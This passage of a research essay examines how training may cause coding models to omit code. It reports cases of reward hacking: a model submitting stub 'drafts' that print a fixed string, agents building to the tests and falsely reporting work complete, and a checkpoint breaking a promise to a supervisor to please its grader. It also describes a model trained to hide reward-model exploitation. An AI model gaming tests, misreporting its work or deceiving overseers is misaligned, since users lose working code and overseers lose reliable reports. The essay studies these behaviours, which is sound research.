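| Training: have raters judge only completeness | Little change | Less | Little change |
| Training: drop the penalty on length | Little change | Little change | Less |
| Training: stop before post-training | Elision already common | Elision rare | Elision rare |

The predictions about data and rewards apply when developers retrain the model from scratch and change only one thing. Extra training at the end gives weaker evidence, because a few thousand examples of complete code would probably reduce elision whatever its cause.

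### Changing the examples

The clearest experiment on training examples concerns prose. In August 2024, Bai, Zhang and colleagues reported in *LongWriter* that none of eight models wrote much more than about 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000 or more. They suspected that the cause was supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. To test this, they took 180,000 samples, removed every answer above a certain length, and trained GLM-4-9B on the rest.

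| Longest sample answer kept | Share of samples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words doubled the length of the longest output but added only about 3,400 samples, so the amount of training data can hardly explain the increase.

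In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept all 180,000 samples and added 6,000 long ones, most between 2,000 and 10,000 words. They scored how closely the model's answers matched a requested length. An exact match scores 100, and an answer less than a third as long as requested scores 0. The table also gives their scores for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Requested length | No long samples added | 6,000 long answers added | 6,000 long texts from pre-training data added | GPT-4 Turbo |
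|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 83.8 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 92.0 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 0 | 80.3 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the long answers helped only on requests for long text, so it didn't simply make the model wordier. Training on long texts from pre-training data, paired with instructions another model wrote for them, didn't help. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the messy formatting of web pages and the unnatural instructions.

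GPT-4 Turbo's scores look much like those of the model without long samples. Its answers may therefore be short because long ones were rare in the fine-tuning data, even if nobody favored brevity, an origin missing from the earlier table. But Bai and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-4 Turbo to check, and a reward for brevity could produce the same scores. A ceiling near 2,000 words also can't explain why a model leaves out a method of a few dozen lines.

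Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing elided code itself in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* They report that pre-trained code models often write meaningless placeholders such as "todo" and `pass`, which they blame on the many placeholders in the pre-training data. They removed the placeholders from 4,995 examples of a kind the models had probably seen before, then briefly trained each model on the cleaned examples. On a set of short Python problems, empty answers fell from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2-3B and from 13 to 4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

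Xuyang and colleagues designed the experiment to compare models fairly, not to find out where placeholders come from, so it leaves several gaps. They also rewrote the training examples in the format the benchmarks expect, and an answer could count as empty because a program failed to find the code in it. They stopped training each model once empty answers fell to about 1% on the same problems, which guaranteed low final counts. A better test would train a second copy on the same reformatted examples with the placeholders left in.

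The starting point is more informative. These models had not yet gone through the usual post-training, although developers sometimes mix instruction examples into pre-training. If they already wrote placeholders, a model can learn to write them without a length penalty or raters who prefer brevity, though that doesn't show how GPT-4 Turbo learned to.

In an older example from hardware design, *ITERTL* (2024) describes models that wrote code for a 4-bit adder, a small circuit, but left out a component the code relied on. The researchers then discarded every example with more than one component and gave such answers the lowest score during training. The new model wrote a complete adder. The researchers changed the examples and the scores together and show only one circuit, so the result doesn't separate the two causes. The filter also removed complete designs with several components, so the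 model may have learned to avoid components altogether.

### Changing the reward

The evidence suggests that reward models favor long answers over short ones. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), researchers trained a model with and without a length penalty. Without it, the answers quickly grew longer while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpret as the model exploiting a reward that favored long answers. Other reward models may differ, but if a chat model becomes terse after reinforcement learning, a deliberate correction for length is at least as plausible a cause as raters preferring short answers.

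Even proof that a developer had deliberately rewarded short code wouldn't show that the motive was to save computation. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a single line of code but often wrote several lines or a large part of a file. If the first line was right, the extra text was rewarded too. The researchers therefore added a strict length reward so that only the relevant line earned credit.

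The form of a penalty matters too. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that penalizing a model for every step could teach it to stop early and leave the problem unsolved. Suppose the penalty deducts 0.0005 points per token, and a full program takes 1,500 tokens and has a 50% chance of earning 1 point. Writing the program scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 points on average. A 20-token stub that earns nothing scores −0.01, so training would favor the stub.

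*FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, avoids this by penalizing length only when the agent succeeds. A successful run of *n* tokens earns

*R* = 1 if *n* ≤ *N*, and *R* = 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*) if *n* > *N*

where *N* is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. Failed runs earn 0. If α is 0.1, a success that takes twice the allowance still earns 0.93, so an unfinished program pays only if it passes the tests. The penalty held down the average number of tokens throughout training. Two developers could both say truthfully that they penalized length, and only one of them would have given the model a reason to leave code out.

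A reward that doesn't depend on length can also produce shirking. In *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to program in Lua. A program that passed all the tests earned 1 point, and in one experiment a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a comparison model trained from the same base.

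A user who saw these drafts might well call the model lazy. The researchers could trace the drafts to the partial credit because they had set the reward and had seen the average partial score rise faster than the full score during training. A prompt test on the finished model would have found the drafts but not the 0.2 points of partial credit.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.1

Developers of closed models seldom describe their training in this much detail. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception. OpenAI said that it had specifically trained the model to follow diff formats because returning only the changed lines costs developers less and is faster than rewriting the whole file. For developers who still wanted whole files, OpenAI doubled the output limit to 32,768 tokens. In its internal tests, the share of unnecessary edits fell from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1.

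The prompting guide includes the program that applied edits in one of these formats, V4A, during training. It doesn't say how many edits GPT-4.1 was trained on, whether the model learned from examples or rewards, or whether anyone removed lazy comments from the data. OpenAI also published no scores for a version of GPT-4.1 without this training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's improvement with diffs came from it.

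Here OpenAI was openly trying to reduce output by letting the model avoid repeating unchanged code. A company can therefore train a model to save tokens without training it to leave out code that the user asked for. The guide also mentions a few cases in which GPT-4.1 resisted very long, repetitive tasks, such as analyzing hundreds of items one by one. It suggests instructing the model firmly or breaking the work into smaller pieces, but does not explain the resistance.

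A prompt test can reveal something about training when the model's output is distinctive. Glukhov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often answered in V4A when the prompt asked for a diff without describing the format. V4A is unusual enough that OpenAI's training is the only likely source. Lazy comments are far less distinctive because programmers have been writing them for decades.

### The same task with and without tests

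Many developers train coding models by rewarding programs that pass tests. This might teach a model to do whatever the tests check and neglect the rest of the request. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) looked for this behavior in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The agent received a working data table written for React and had to rebuild it for Angular, another framework for web interfaces. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts and explicitly ruled out a one-piece demonstration.

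The researchers scored every result with 222 tests of the table's behavior. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another six, it could run them and see which ones failed, but the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, the agent could use the tests, and the prompt left out this warning and some other guidance.

The tests operate a web page, so they need a demonstration program that uses the library. Ma and colleagues checked whether this program relied on the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

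| Access to tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with part of the library bypassed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148–189 | 0 of 6 |
| Allowed, with a warning | 161–222 | 2 of 6 |
| Allowed, without the warning | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

In the worst case, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, with no library, and reported the work complete. In other runs the library existed, but the demonstration had its own copy of the same functions. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one such run, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change in a run that used its library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

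Assuming the 18 runs are independent, the split of 7 of 12 against 0 of 6 has a p-value of about 0.04. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because none of the six agents without tests wrote a demonstration. The researchers wrote one for each and connected it to the agent's library, so those agents had no demonstration in which to duplicate the code. They could still have left a function out of the library entirely, which happened in three of the 12 runs with tests and none of the six without. That difference could easily be due to chance. Requiring a demonstration in every run would make the comparison fair.

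The pattern fits training that rewards passing tests. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In the only run that scored 161, GPT-5.5 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a proper library.

But all three conditions used the same two trained models, so the experiment varied what an agent could see while working, not its training. A model could have learned to write for the tests from the code of human programmers, who also do this under pressure. Or the agent may have treated a list of failing tests as the most precise statement of what the user wanted. Ma and colleagues say their study can't settle whether training on test results is responsible. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and using the library properly, and then give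 both this task.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gets closer to the effects of training. The researchers define "reward-seeking" as a tendency to do what a grader is thought to reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. A reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave alike when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what users want.

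Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. When the stated preference conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and did what the user wanted. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as fact. These documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but not how a model behaves, so the model can't copy behavior from them.

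A single belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing more of them, it may have concluded that users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

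A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader favors. Any effect the documents have on both copies, such as making comprehensions more familiar, largely cancels out.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), first checks the method on three copies of an open model, which the researchers trained to please different parties: users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already tended to favor the grader.

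They then applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

The two copies of the model differed most in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

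| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both checkpoints had the same pre-training and learned from the same invented documents, so neither forum posts nor a bias in the documents can explain why the gap grew. Something in the reinforcement learning between the two checkpoints must have widened it. No test on a finished model alone could show this.

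It is less certain that the change was in reward-seeking. A later checkpoint might recall the documents more often because it absorbed them better or reasoned longer, which would magnify an existing preference for the grader. The small changes in the other gaps don't exclude this, since better recall can't magnify a preference that barely exists. Højmark and colleagues found that none of these explanations accounted for the results, but they studied a single run and had no run with a different reward for comparison. The trend was also weaker and less consistent on exercises from Aider's benchmark, the most ordinary programming tasks in the set.

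None of these tasks measured missing code, but the same method could be used to study it. One copy of a model could learn that the grader rewards short code with placeholders and that users want every line, and another copy could learn the reverse. Suppose the first copy left out much more code than the second when both were made from a late checkpoint, but only slightly more when both were made from an early one. The omissions would then have a motivational explanation, because they would depend on what the model expects a grader to reward. Reinforcement learning would have strengthened that dependence. If both copies left out the same amount at every stage, a habit learned from the training text would be a more likely explanation.

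### What outsiders can establish about a closed model

Højmark and colleagues could run this comparison because OpenAI took part and supplied the checkpoints. Outsiders usually have access only to the finished model, though they sometimes have a few earlier snapshots too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how much more a company can find out. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

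An outsider with enough saved answers could have noticed the increase in goblin mentions, and perhaps its link to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI could also compare the scores answers received in training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. During training, these creatures also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many more mentions of them.

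GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Someone testing prompts only on GPT-5.5 could easily have ruled out the true source, because the habit persisted without the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. Lazy comments could spread similarly from brief chat answers to long files. Even OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the suspect reward, so its explanation relies on agreement among several kinds of records.

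OpenAI has not published the corresponding records for GPT-4 Turbo, which would be the reward scores for complete and abbreviated answers to the same request, the number of lazy comments in the fine-tuning data, and the rate of elision at each checkpoint. Outsiders can still establish which prompts and formats change the amount of missing code, and between which snapshots the amount changed. By training open models, they can also show that a proposed cause can produce elision. Without OpenAI's records, they can't show that it did so in GPT-4 Turbo, determine how much each of several causes contributed, or learn whether anyone at OpenAI intended the elision.

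An experiment could test how far prompts alone can narrow down the origin of elision. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open model that they had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this, so that other researchers could practice uncovering it. Four teams had earlier investigated a similar model without knowing its hidden objective. To set up a similar test for elision, researchers could train three copies of an open model, one for each origin in the table, until all three left out about the same amount of code. Investigators who could only send prompts would then try to match each copy to its origin. Random guessing would get one in three right on average.
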